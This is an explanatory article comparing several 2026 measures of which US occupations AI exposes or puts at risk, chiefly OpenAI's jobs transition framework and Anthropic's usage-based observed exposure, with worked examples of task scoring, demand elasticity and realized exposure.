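# OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework Compared with Other 2026 Measures of Which Occupations AI Puts at Risk

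## What it means to say that an occupation is exposed to AI

Economists who study how a new technology affects jobs usually split an occupation into tasks, judge which tasks the technology could do or speed up, and combine those judgments into one figure for the occupation. For artificial intelligence (AI), they call this figure exposure. It measures the extent to which AI could do or assist the occupation's tasks, regardless of what happens to the jobs.

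Between November 2025 and September 2026, five organizations published measures of how AI may affect US occupations. They are the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic; the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the government's employment figures; Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University; and the consultancy McKinsey. The occupations listed first suggest that the measures only partly agree about which jobs are most exposed. Computer programmers come first in Anthropic's ranking, and writers and authors come first for projected job loss in Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*. The examples of high-risk work in OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) start with data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders. The publishers did not all count the same thing, so a difference between two lists may be a real disagreement about jobs or only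 a difference in what each one counted.

### From tasks to an occupation

Nearly all of this work relies on O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database that describes the tasks, activities and abilities of each occupation. Its *Task Statements* file lists 18,796 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. Its *Task Ratings* file gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 894 occupations. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0; all other tasks are "supplemental".

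O\*NET also groups tasks into broader activities that several occupations share. Some researchers score these activities instead of the tasks, but a single score for a shared activity hides differences between occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study that four of the five publishers draw on, gives the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions". For a casino cage worker, this means cashing checks for patrons across a counter, while for an online merchant it means emailing a confirmation. A language model is far more useful for the second task than for the first.

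After scoring each task, researchers must decide how much weight to give it. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Anthropic and OpenAI's report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), both weight tasks by the share of working time they take. Those shares are estimates, because O\*NET's task ratings cover frequency but not duration. Digital Planet weights tasks by frequency and relevance, in effect by how many times a year an average worker does each one. An hourly task counts as 2,080 repetitions a year, and a task done more than once a week counts as 104. A one-minute hourly check therefore gets twenty times the weight of a report that takes two afternoons a week, which seems hard to defend as a measure of how people spend their working time.

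The general method is much older than language models. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) lists earlier uses, including estimates of how many jobs could be moved offshore or done from home.

### The score for a single task

Eloundou and colleagues asked raters one main question about each task: would access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality? "No loss" meant that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The answers translate into three scores:

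- 1 if the model alone could halve the time;
- 0.5 if the model alone could not, but software that somebody could build on top of it would;
- 0 otherwise.

The researchers call the 50% line "somewhat arbitrary." They set it high partly because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters estimated. The score concerns a person's time and does not separate automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it.

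Take an imaginary clinic assistant with three tasks. The assistant spends 30% of the week authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies, which is a real O\*NET task with a score of 1. Another 50% goes on matching the clinic's records to insurers' files; suppose a model could speed this up only inside purpose-built software, for a score of 0.5. The last 20% is drawing blood, which scores 0. Weighted by time, the occupation's score is

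0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.55.

The score depends heavily on how one counts software-dependent tasks. The assistant scores 0.30 if one counts only what the model can do by itself, and 0.80 if one counts software-dependent tasks in full, as Richmond's definition of theoretical exposure (exposure judged from what AI is able to do) appears to do. The task weights also matter, though less in this example. Eloundou and colleagues ignore time shares and count a core task as 2 and a supplemental one as 1. If the first two tasks are core and the third is supplemental, the score becomes (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.60 instead of 0.55.

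In the real data, the human raters' scores imply that 2.3% of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed when only the unaided model counts. The figure rises to 21.6% if tasks that need added software get half weight, and to 47.3% if they get full weight. The raters and tasks were the same in each case, so the whole difference comes from how much weight is given to software that mostly did not exist at the time.

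The scores are rough for other reasons too. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They were familiar with language models but knew little about most of the occupations. GPT-4 also rated every task, and it chose the same one of the three labels as the humans 65.6% of the time. The two sets of ratings appear considerably closer when averaged over whole occupations. Some results are still odd, such as the fairly high exposure of barbers, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. More seriously, they concede that most of the analysis fails if an occupation can't be divided into separate tasks, either because one task depends on another or because competent work requires something no task statement mentions. Later measures share this weakness, and BLS's *Artificial Intelligence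 (AI) exposure categories* acknowledges it in all five of its data sources.

The scores are also old. The raters had in mind the models then available through ChatGPT, which were the GPT-3.5 family, and Anthropic describes the score as linked to the capabilities of early 2023. Richmond gives the example of two software developer tasks, training users and meeting with management, that rank as less exposed in the old data but that AI can now do in some formats. Old scores are mostly too low, because a model can still halve the time for any task it could in 2023, while a task scored 0 then may now deserve a higher score. The 2026 measures therefore probably understate theoretical exposure, by more in some occupations than in others.

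### Five quantities that often get confused

News coverage tends to use "exposed", "at risk" and "automatable" interchangeably, but these terms can refer to at least five different quantities. The clinic assistant has a different value for each.

Theoretical exposure is the one just computed, and it depends only on what AI is able to do.

Anthropic has never observed its model, Claude, doing the drug-refill task, although it thinks the score of 1 is correct. So 30% of the assistant's week is exposed in theory but absent from the usage data. Legal constraints, missing software or the need for a person to check the result could each explain such a gap. The usage figures are also limited because the companies match conversations to tasks without seeing who is typing. If a shop owner asks ChatGPT to reconcile the month's accounts, the conversation can count as use in bookkeeping even though no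 bookkeeper was involved.

A rank shows only how an occupation compares with others. BLS converts every score into a percentile, the share of occupations that score strictly lower, and then sorts occupations into four categories. The clinic assistant's 0.55 would probably rank well above the middle, since human raters gave the average occupation about 0.30. But if AI improved and every score doubled, the ranks would stay the same. BLS warns that "very high" exposure is relative to other occupations and does not imply any absolute level.

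Automatable hours are the working time that machines could take over. In the McKinsey report *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate that existing technology could in principle automate about 57% of US work hours, 44% through software "agents" and 13% through robots. That figure isn't directly comparable with an exposure score, which counts tasks that would take half the time or less, even if a person still does the rest. The assistant's occupation is 80% exposed on the broadest count, but if software exactly halved the time for both exposed tasks, it would free 40% of the hours. McKinsey's estimate also includes physical work and technologies shown only in a laboratory, so drawing blood could count toward it, although that task's language-model exposure score is 0.

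Projected job loss requires the most assumptions, because a researcher must also assume how fast employers will adopt AI and how employment will respond. The 0.55 doesn't show whether the clinic will end up with fewer assistants, since it might see more patients instead. Digital Planet does project job loss, and it calls the share of an occupation's jobs that would be lost the occupation's vulnerability. It projects a loss of 9.3 million jobs across the economy over two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million, and deliberately leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a second McKinsey report, gives a similar number, roughly 11 million, but this is the number of workers in declining occupations who may need to move to other work, in an economy that could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

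Exposure has been a poor guide to job loss before. Anthropic cites a prominent attempt to measure which jobs employers could send abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth. Richmond and BLS both state that their categories are not forecasts of job loss, and only Digital Planet projects job losses for each occupation as its main result.

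### The five measures side by side

| Publisher | Date | Unit | Occupations | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by Richmond | April 2026 | One of four groups | 921 | Where might jobs be automated, reorganized or added first? |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Percent of task time, adjusted for type of use | About 800 | Which tasks do people already give to Claude at work? |
| BLS | August 2026 | One of four relative categories | 831 | How exposed is an occupation compared with others? |
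| Tufts, by Digital Planet | March 2026 | Percent of jobs lost | 784 | How many jobs could go in two to five years? |
| McKinsey, by Yee and colleagues and Ramírez and colleagues | November 2025 and September 2026 | Percent of work hours; number of workers | 22 broad groups in the 2025 report | How much work could machines do, and how many people may have to move? |

The OpenAI report is dated April 2026. Axios covered it on April 16 in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), and OpenAI's web summary followed on April 25. OpenAI also gives April as the report's date when it introduces a later version for the European Union. Anthropic's paper was out by March 6, when Fortune covered it in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026). For Tufts, the table gives the month of the public event on the findings, and for BLS, the month the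 agency last modified its page.

The occupation counts differ mainly because official classifications divide up American work differently. O\*NET has 1,016 occupation titles, 923 of them with data, built on the 867 occupations in the government's standard classification. It has more titles because it splits some standard occupations more finely. For instance, O\*NET lists chief sustainability officers separately, while employment statistics count them as chief executives. Richmond's 921 is nearly the full set of 923, so OpenAI seems to have worked at O\*NET's level of detail. Anthropic refers to "around 800 unique occupations" and does not explain the number, but it is probably what remains after merging the finer entries.

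BLS starts from a different list, the 831 occupations for which it publishes employment projections. The list includes catch-all entries (those ending in "all other") on which O\*NET collects no task data. BLS kept occupations with gaps and predicted the missing ranks for 75 of them. Digital Planet also starts from BLS's projection list, matches it to O\*NET tasks, and leaves out occupations without usable figures. It excludes fishing and hunting workers because their employment numbers are missing, and its calculation of total losses also skips any entry without valid figures for employment and median pay. Its separate exposure ranking is even shorter, at 757 occupations, presumably because some occupations have none of the three scores that go into it.

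Splitting or merging occupations in a list changes how many rank near the top without changing anyone's work, so shares of jobs are safer to compare than shares of occupations. Richmond found that 18% of jobs face relatively high automation risk, a figure in which a large occupation like customer service counts in proportion to its size. The 21.6% from Eloundou and colleagues is a share of occupations, so customer service representatives count the same as roof bolters in mines.

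## OpenAI's framework: exposure, the need for a person, and demand

Richmond puts 18% of US jobs at high automation risk. In the same data, about 54% of jobs are in occupations where people could use AI extensively, so two thirds of these exposed jobs fall outside the high-risk group. For some of them, cheaper output should attract enough new business to keep the workers employed, and for the rest, a person will still have to do part of the work. OpenAI therefore argues that exposure alone, which measures where AI could do the tasks, can't show which jobs will shrink.

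Richmond argues that an occupation with moderate exposure can still face disruption if the exposed tasks are central to it, employers don't strictly need a person for the job, and lower prices bring in little new demand. Some administrative jobs seem to meet these conditions, which would put them at more risk than their exposure rankings suggest.

### Three questions and four groups

Richmond sorts 921 occupations by asking three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order:

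1. Could people use AI extensively in this occupation? If not, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change.
2. Would using AI probably reduce the number of workers needed? If not, the occupation is one that could grow with AI.
3. Could the work go on with much less human involvement? If so, the occupation is at high automation risk. If not, it will reorganize.

| Group | Share of jobs | Millions of jobs | Typical occupations |
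|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 27 | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders, customer service representatives, some bookkeepers |
| Reorganize | 24% | 35 | Accountants, financial analysts, lawyers, human resources specialists |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 18 | Tutors, mental-health counselors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 | Electricians, plumbers, roofers, construction laborers, many food-service workers |

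The job counts here are the shares multiplied by a total of 147.9 million jobs. The examples come from OpenAI's web summary and from Axios, because Richmond does not list occupations by group. They are only a rough guide, since the two sources classify some jobs differently. Axios puts software developers among the jobs that could grow and teachers among those with less immediate change, while OpenAI gives both as "plausible examples" of jobs that will reorganize.

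Richmond also expects AI to reduce the need for workers in the jobs that reorganize, and warns that employment there may decline. Together with the 18%, this group makes up 42% of jobs, or about 62 million. OpenAI's web summary describes the group more gently, as jobs likely to reorganize rather than disappear.

The question about worker numbers comes before the one about human involvement, so an occupation that doesn't strictly need a person can still count as growing. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, gives travel agents as an example: the classification doesn't require a human travel agent, but lower prices should expand demand.

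Richmond recommends different policies for each group, so an occupation placed in the wrong group could get the wrong kind of help. Workers at high automation risk would get early-warning systems, help with job changes and retraining. Richmond emphasizes staffing standards and professional guidance for jobs that reorganize, and training more people and widening access to the services for jobs that grow.

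Richmond answers the question about extensive use with the 2023 task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, apparently counting software-dependent tasks at full weight. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call those scores a central input to the debate about the future of work and argue that the scores have widened the gaps between research and policy. Richmond doesn't specify whether the scores come from the human raters or from GPT-4. At full weight, the average occupation scores 0.46 on the human ratings and 0.55 on the GPT-4 ratings, so the choice could move occupations near the cutoff from one side to the other. The cutoff is also somewhat unclear, because a note to one chart puts it at roughly 15 hours of a 40-hour week (37.5%), while a label on the same chart calls it a "half-week cutoff".

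### Which jobs need a person

Richmond's term for the need for a person is human necessity. Richmond had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, look for three kinds of it:

- Regulatory and accountability necessity means that a licensed person must approve or make decisions, or that someone has to take responsibility for the result. Judges are an example.
- Relational necessity means that the value of the service depends on trust, care, persuasion, teaching or human connection, as with teachers.
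- Physical necessity means that the job requires action in the real world, as with plumbers and physical therapists.

When more than one kind of necessity applies, the occupation gets a single label, with physical taking priority over regulatory and regulatory over relational. The labels are applied inconsistently to nurses. Richmond lists them as an example of relational necessity, although the priority rule should make them physical, as they are in his European version. This probably doesn't affect the four groups, since any of the three labels keeps an occupation out of the high-risk group. But it could matter for how long the protection lasts, because better robots would weaken physical necessity, while relational necessity depends largely on what people prefer today.

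Richmond defines human necessity strictly, leaving out a general preference for dealing with people. AI may already be able to do nearly all the tasks of a virtual customer service representative, yet many callers still want to speak to a human. Because that preference doesn't count, customer service representatives have no human necessity under this definition and can fall into the high-risk group. If companies find that customers leave when no person answers the phone, the 18% is too high, though companies might also decide to accept the complaints.

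A job that still needs a person may employ fewer people, depending on how much demand grows. In Richmond's example, lawyers remain necessary, but the profession shrinks if each lawyer handles much more work and lower fees bring in few new clients.

### How demand decides between more jobs and fewer

Demand elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% price cut raises purchases by 15%, the elasticity is −1.5. Demand is elastic when purchases change by a larger percentage than the price, and inelastic when they change by a smaller one.

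Richmond had no measured elasticities for the 921 occupations, so asked a GPT model to estimate them. The model received each occupation's title, description, tasks and broader work activities from O\*NET. Richmond asked it to identify what the occupation produces, such as legal advice or restaurant service, and estimate how much more of it customers would buy over the next two to three years if the price fell by 10% and the quality stayed the same. The model was instructed to estimate a larger increase where lower prices would bring in new buyers or more frequent use, and a smaller one where emergencies, legal mandates, public budgets or insurance payments fix the quantity.

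The estimates run from near 0 to about −1.8. Graphic designers and software developers are among the most elastic occupations, physical therapists and editors are in the middle, and firefighters and chief executives are at the inelastic end. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, writes in National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* that demand for chief executives is inelastic because each company needs only one. Strain reviews the framework favorably and discloses having worked with OpenAI.

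Richmond prints no formula for getting from an elasticity to a change in employment, so the calculation that follows is only an illustration. It uses a simple model from Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, in which the number of workers needed equals the quantity demanded divided by output per worker. In a competitive market, the price equals the wage divided by output per worker, so a productivity gain passes fully into the price. If the wage and the elasticity *e* stay constant, a 10% productivity gain multiplies employment by

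1.1^(|*e*| − 1).

In an example occupation, 100 workers produce 100 units. Each worker's output then rises by 10%, and the price falls by about 9%. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, customers buy 104.9 units, which takes only 95.3 workers, so employment falls by about 5%. At −1.5, customers buy 115.4 units, which takes 104.9 workers, so employment rises by about 5%. At −1, customers buy 110 units, which still takes 100 workers, so employment doesn't change.

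The direction of the effect thus depends on whether the elasticity is above or below −1. An estimate of −0.8 implies a job loss of about 2%, and an estimate of −1.2 implies a gain of about 2%. This small difference between two guesses determines whether a highly exposed occupation counts as growing.

Full pass-through is a generous assumption. If the workers' wages make up only 40% of the price and no other cost changes, the same 10% productivity gain would lower the price by 3.6%. At an elasticity of −1.5, employment would then fall by about 4% instead of rising by 5%. To avoid job losses, the elasticity would have to be around −2.6, well beyond any estimate on Richmond's chart. Richmond also counts some other sources of new demand, such as shorter waits and better quality, which would help offset this. But in the European version, Richmond acknowledges having no separate data on how much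 of a productivity gain reaches customers as lower prices.

The elasticity can also change over time, as Bessen shows with cotton cloth. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. By 2011 the US industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed 16,000 production workers, down from more than 300,000 in 1958. Trade explains some of that decline, but Bessen attributes most of the long-run pattern to falling elasticity. Price cuts brought in many new buyers when cloth was expensive, but they increased sales little once most people had enough. Richmond similarly concedes that AI might eventually make some work so cheap and abundant that demand can't keep up. An occupation that grows with AI in the next three years may therefore shrink later.

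### How far to trust the elasticities

Richmond calls elasticity the least directly observed part of the framework. The method follows the spirit of *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026). That paper compared GPT's classifications and ratings with more than 1,000 tasks that people had annotated, and found GPT generally indistinguishable from the human evaluators.

That result is encouraging for human necessity, which is at least a matter of classification, but it is much less relevant to elasticity. Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT judge qualities of a text, such as how "pro innovation" a speech is, and checked that its answers came from the text and not from memorized facts. An O\*NET profile describes tasks but not how customers respond to prices, so the model has to estimate elasticity from its background knowledge.

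The usual remedy is to check a sample of the model's answers against reliable data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers can't assess the model's errors without such a sample, and that seemingly harmless choices of model or prompt can change the results dramatically. Richmond identifies the model as GPT-5.4 in the main text but as GPT-5.4-mini in the appendix.

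Richmond makes a few comparisons with published research instead of using a validation sample, and finds the estimates "largely consistent" with that research. Autor and Dorn found in 2013 that demand for manual work is often relatively inelastic, which agrees with the model's figures of −0.7 for childcare workers and −0.8 for maids. The comparison for teachers is weaker. Angerhofer and colleagues found an elasticity of −0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, while the model's estimates for teachers range from −0.3 to −0.45. The Wisconsin figure also seems to describe the market for teachers' labor rather than demand for schooling. Richmond names home health aides among the least elastic occupations, but the model's estimate for them, −0.8, is about twice as large as its estimates for teachers.

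Richmond also reports almost no correlation between elasticity and exposure, and treats this as a reason to look beyond exposure. That is a good argument if the elasticity estimates are right, because a highly exposed job would then be about as likely as any other to have elastic demand. But the correlation would also be near zero if the estimates were pure noise.

OpenAI's web summary lists mental-health counselors and some health-care professionals among the jobs that could grow with AI, on the grounds that many people can't currently afford or easily reach these services. Yet Richmond's appendix notes that health and care occupations tend to get low elasticities, while sales, marketing, travel, hospitality and entertainment get high ones. Counselors may be an exception, or the examples may not come from the model's results. The 12% share of jobs that could grow with AI depends directly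 on these elasticity estimates and deserves the least confidence of the four shares.

### Realized exposure and the "three times" claim

Richmond then compares the four groups with actual ChatGPT use by measuring realized exposure, the share of an occupation's task time that is theoretically exposed and also appears in work-related ChatGPT use. The measure covers consumer conversations from the second half of 2025, so it probably misses much of the AI use through company systems.

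The calculation compares a task's share of all working time in the United States with its share of work-related ChatGPT use. If a task takes up 2% of working time and accounts for 2% of ChatGPT use, Richmond treats it as fully realized. If it accounts for only 1% of use, he treats it as half realized. At 6%, the task would appear three times as often as expected, but a cap keeps it at fully realized. Without the cap, heavy use for one popular task could hide how rarely people use ChatGPT for the rest of the job.

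For the imaginary clinic assistant, theoretical exposure is 80% if software-dependent tasks count in full. Suppose that drug refills, 30% of the week, appear in ChatGPT use at a tenth of the expected rate, and that matching records, 50% of the week, appears at half the expected rate. Realized exposure is then

0.30 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.28.

The 28% depends on the mix of conversations, not their total number, so it isn't the share of the week that assistants spend using ChatGPT. If everyone used ChatGPT twice as much for the same things, the figure would stay the same. Richmond plans to index future updates to the current level so that they show growth, which may solve this problem.

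The first two columns of figures below show Richmond's employment-weighted averages for the four groups. The last column shows realized exposure divided by theoretical exposure.

| Group | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Realized part of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
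| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond considers these figures a validation of the framework, because the high-risk jobs have both the most realized exposure and the largest gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. This is weak validation, because realized exposure can't exceed theoretical exposure, so groups with more theoretical exposure will tend to have more realized exposure too. High-risk jobs have 3.3 times the theoretical exposure of jobs with less immediate change, and that alone would explain most of the difference in use. Relative to what AI could do, use is similar in all four groups and highest in the jobs that could grow. The figures are useful for showing that people use ChatGPT for only a fraction of the tasks it could help with, but they provide little evidence about whether human necessity and demand belong in the framework.

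The best-known claim from these data is that ChatGPT use is about three times as high in the riskiest jobs, but accounts differ on the comparison group. Richmond compares high-risk jobs with jobs "facing less immediate pressure", Axios with less-exposed jobs, and OpenAI's web summary with "the workforce more broadly".

None of these comparisons comes to exactly three using the published averages. High-risk jobs have 3.7 times the realized exposure of jobs with less immediate change, so "about three times" is a slight understatement if that is the comparison meant. They have only 1.8 times the average for all jobs, which works out at 13.5%, so the web summary's version looks wrong. All three highly exposed groups combined have 3.1 times the exposure of jobs with less immediate change. The claim may have come from that comparison, or Richmond may have used a count of conversations without the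 cap.

OpenAI doesn't know the users' occupations, so the data can't show what workers in these jobs do with AI, although Axios also describes the finding that way.

### Unclear rules and a missing appendix

The usage data may have played a part in sorting the occupations. In the introduction, Richmond describes three inputs and a separate check against ChatGPT use. But a later page adds a fourth question, whether people already use AI meaningfully for these tasks, and the appendix lists observed use among the measures that determine an occupation's group. If use helped determine the groups, finding more of it in the high-risk jobs would be partly circular.

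The group with less immediate change has two definitions. In the flowchart, it contains occupations where people can't use AI extensively. In the text, Richmond defines it as the jobs for which exposure, necessity and elasticity together don't yet point to one clear outcome. A roofing job would be among the 46% because AI can't replace a roof, while a highly exposed office job might be there because the evidence conflicts. The group's low average exposure of 27.4% suggests that most of its occupations fit the flowchart's definition, but some could still be highly exposed.

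The job totals vary too. Richmond gives 147.9 million in the flowchart and 153.7 million in the text, while OpenAI's web summary gives about 148 million in the text and 152 million in its flowchart. The discrepancy matters little, since 18% of jobs is 26.6 million using the lowest total and 27.7 million using the highest. In one place, Richmond also gives the share of jobs reorganizing as 25% instead of 24%, probably because of rounding.

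In April, Richmond promised a technical appendix with further details and robustness tests, which could settle most of these questions. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the appendix or a revised US edition. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing platform Upwork, covers demand for freelance work and does not update the framework.

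The European version is currently the best guide to the sorting rules. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026) introduced it on June 29 and covers 2,609 occupations. The high-risk group is smaller than in the United States, at 14% of employment, and the reorganizing group is larger, at 27%. Another 12% of employment could grow with AI, and the remaining 47% faces less immediate change. The cutoff for exposure is 50%, and an exposed occupation counts as growing if AI's estimated net effect on its employment is above zero. Richmond calculates this effect by adding two model-based estimates: the labor saved if output stayed the same, and the labor needed for the extra output that AI makes possible. The median elasticity is about −0.7, which in the simple model above would mean a job loss of about 3% for a 10% productivity gain.

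Richmond attributes Europe's smaller high-risk share to its mix of occupations, with relatively more people in manufacturing, skilled trades, care and public services. A change in the classification rules may also explain part of the difference. In the US report, Richmond describes jobs with weak human necessity and an "ambiguous" demand response as high-risk. The European version puts jobs with weak human necessity and an estimated decline of no more than 0.5% in the reorganizing group, which would lower Europe's high-risk share. The European version also has no check against European usage data.

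### Effects outside the framework

Richmond says a critical limitation of the framework is its simplified picture of how tasks fit together. If AI takes over the easy parts of a job, the worker has more time for the hard parts, which may become more valuable. Employers may also wait to adopt AI until it can handle a whole bundle of linked tasks, rather than adopting it gradually as each task becomes possible. Richmond thinks the framework may therefore overstate how often AI will replace people and understate how often it will help them or change their work.

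*Predicting AI job exposure*, an essay skeptical of such predictions, proposes testing the methods on past technologies, starting with accounting. Businesses spent a century automating accounting with calculating machines, mainframes and spreadsheets, yet the number of accountants kept rising. A score based only on exposure would have ranked accountants among the most threatened workers. OpenAI's framework does better, at least in principle, because it allows for companies buying more analysis when it gets cheaper. It would still have missed the new regulations that required more accounting and the changes in the job itself.

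The framework does worse on the essay's example of newspapers. The internet hardly changed what it took to be a good journalist, but it destroyed the local advertising monopolies that paid journalists' salaries. Nobody could have foreseen that from a list of a journalist's tasks. Richmond acknowledges that the framework does not fully capture spillovers between occupations or wider effects through wages, incomes and prices. A job could therefore be classed among the 46% with less immediate change while AI undermines the business that pays for it.

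## Anthropic's measure: the tasks people already give to Claude

Anthropic builds its measure from records of Claude use, whereas OpenAI uses ChatGPT records mainly to check groups it has already formed. Anthropic considers what people already do with AI a better predictor of job effects than what AI could do. If a task appears regularly in work-related Claude use, at least some people have overcome the legal and practical obstacles that can prevent people from using AI for tasks it could do. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, assume that any effects on employment will first reach the occupations with the most such tasks, and hope to identify vulnerable jobs "before displacement is visible."

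Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's task time covered by work-related Claude use, with automated use weighted more heavily. Anthropic calls it a measure of "AI displacement risk", although it doesn't include demand or the need for a person, the two factors OpenAI adds to exposure.

The case for usage data depends on how much they add to the 2023 task scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of Claude use goes to tasks that score 0.5 or 1, so the scores are good at ruling tasks out, but they are much worse at predicting which feasible tasks people will give to Claude. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested this in *Who Counts as Exposed?* by pairing feasible tasks that count as used in Anthropic's data with feasible tasks that don't. The 2023 score picked out the used task about 54% of the time, barely better than the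 50% expected by chance.

Usage data therefore capture something the old scores miss, though it could reflect Claude's customers rather than the tasks. Mouchel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also had seven AI models rate every task again. The combined ratings, which were not fitted to usage data, picked out the used task 60% to 65% of the time, depending on how finely the researchers graded them. So at least part of the pattern in Claude use seems to come from the tasks themselves.

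### The Economic Index

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's running record of what people use Claude for. For each edition, Anthropic matches a sample of anonymized Claude use to O\*NET tasks. The sample combines conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service, with use through the application programming interface (API), which lets companies build Claude into their own software.

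The January 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), covers use in November 2025. According to the news site iAfrica, it analyzed 1 million consumer conversations and 1 million API calls. Anthropic had Claude label each one as work, personal or educational. Observed exposure depends on that label, because a personal request for help with a poem shouldn't count toward the exposure of poets.

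The same edition contains a forerunner of observed exposure, an estimate of how much of each job Claude could do. Anthropic weighted each job's tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them. By this estimate, Claude could do a large part of the job in occupations such as data-entry keyer and database architect. Success rates fell as tasks got longer. The March measure doesn't include success rates, so a task counts as covered if enough people try it with Claude, even if the results are often poor.

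### From conversations to a score

Mouchel and colleagues give Anthropic's full formula, in which a task scores 0 unless its theoretical score is at least 0.5 and it appears at least 100 times in the work-related data. Software-dependent tasks can meet the first threshold. The second is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a total of around 4 million conversations and API calls.

A task that passes both tests scores

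½ + ½ × (*C* × *a* + *P*) ÷ (*C* + *P*),

where *C* is the number of work-related Claude.ai conversations about the task, *a* is the share of those conversations that are automated, and *P* is the number of API calls. The score is 0.5 if people only use Claude to help them with the task, and 1 if all the use is automated. Suppose a task appears in 300 conversations, 40% of them automated, and in 100 API calls. Automated use is then 120 + 100 = 220 out of 400, or 55%, and the task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775.

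Anthropic defines automated use fairly broadly. A conversation qualifies if the user gives an instruction, such as to translate a document, and leaves the rest to Claude. It also qualifies if the user keeps sending the work back with corrections, such as asking for a more casual email, although a person is still supervising. Anthropic counts all API calls as automated, reasoning that companies use the API to integrate Claude more deeply into their workflows. But some of those companies may be building tools that help employees without replacing anyone.

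An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. Claude itself estimates the times. Take an occupation with three tasks that fill 50%, 30% and 20% of the week. If people use Claude for the longest task only in automated ways, for the next only as an assistant, and for the shortest not at all, observed exposure is

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.65.

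Tasks that fill 80% of the week have some Claude use, and counting the second task at half weight brings the figure down to 65%. This isn't the share of the week in which Claude does the work. A task with 100 uses gets the same score as one with 100,000 if the mix of use is the same, whereas OpenAI's realized exposure rises with a task's share of ChatGPT use, up to a cap.

The threshold also makes a task's score jump from 0 at 99 uses to at least 0.5 at 100. Anthropic doesn't adjust the threshold for the number of people who do the task, so a task in a very small occupation could fall below it even if everyone in the occupation used Claude. A task that millions of people do can pass even when hardly any of them use Claude for it.

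Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that "there are judgment calls involved at every step", including what counts as significant use and how much extra weight automation should get. They say the ranking of jobs hardly changes when they make these choices differently. This is to be expected for the automation weight, because *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that automated and augmentative queries were about equally common for most tasks in Claude data from August 2025. Leaving aside API calls, most tasks above the threshold would then score close to 0.75, and a different weight would change nearly all of their scores by a similar amount.

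A stable ranking is good evidence that computer programmers belong near the top of this dataset. It doesn't support the percentages, which would change a lot if augmentative use counted in full. Every version of the ranking uses the same conversations, so comparing versions can't show whether those conversations are biased.

The 2023 scores also limit the measure. A task that Eloundou and colleagues considered infeasible scores 0, however often people now give it to Claude. Such tasks accounted for only 3% of use, so this has probably made little difference so far, but the rule excludes tasks that AI has become able to do since 2023. Massenkoff and McCrory say the 2023 scores could be updated.

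### The most and least exposed occupations

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5%. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1% and data-entry keyers at 67.1%, according to the chart of the ten most exposed occupations reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Market research analysts also exceed 60%. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils AI Exposure Index, Putting Programmers at Highest Automation Risk* also places medical record specialists in the top group, and Massenkoff and McCrory name financial analysts among the most exposed.

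These occupations rank high for different reasons. Programmers rank high because people use Claude heavily for coding. The main tasks of customer service representatives increasingly appear in API traffic, which suggests that companies are building Claude into their support systems. Much of a data-entry keyer's job is a single task, reading source documents and entering the data, which users often automate with Claude.

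At the other end, 30% of workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, bartenders, dishwashers, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Much of their work is physical, which Anthropic covers in a separate robot index, but a zero means only that no task in the occupation passed both tests. Of the 17,992 tasks in Anthropic's file, Mouchel and colleagues count 1,354 (7.5%) with a score above zero.

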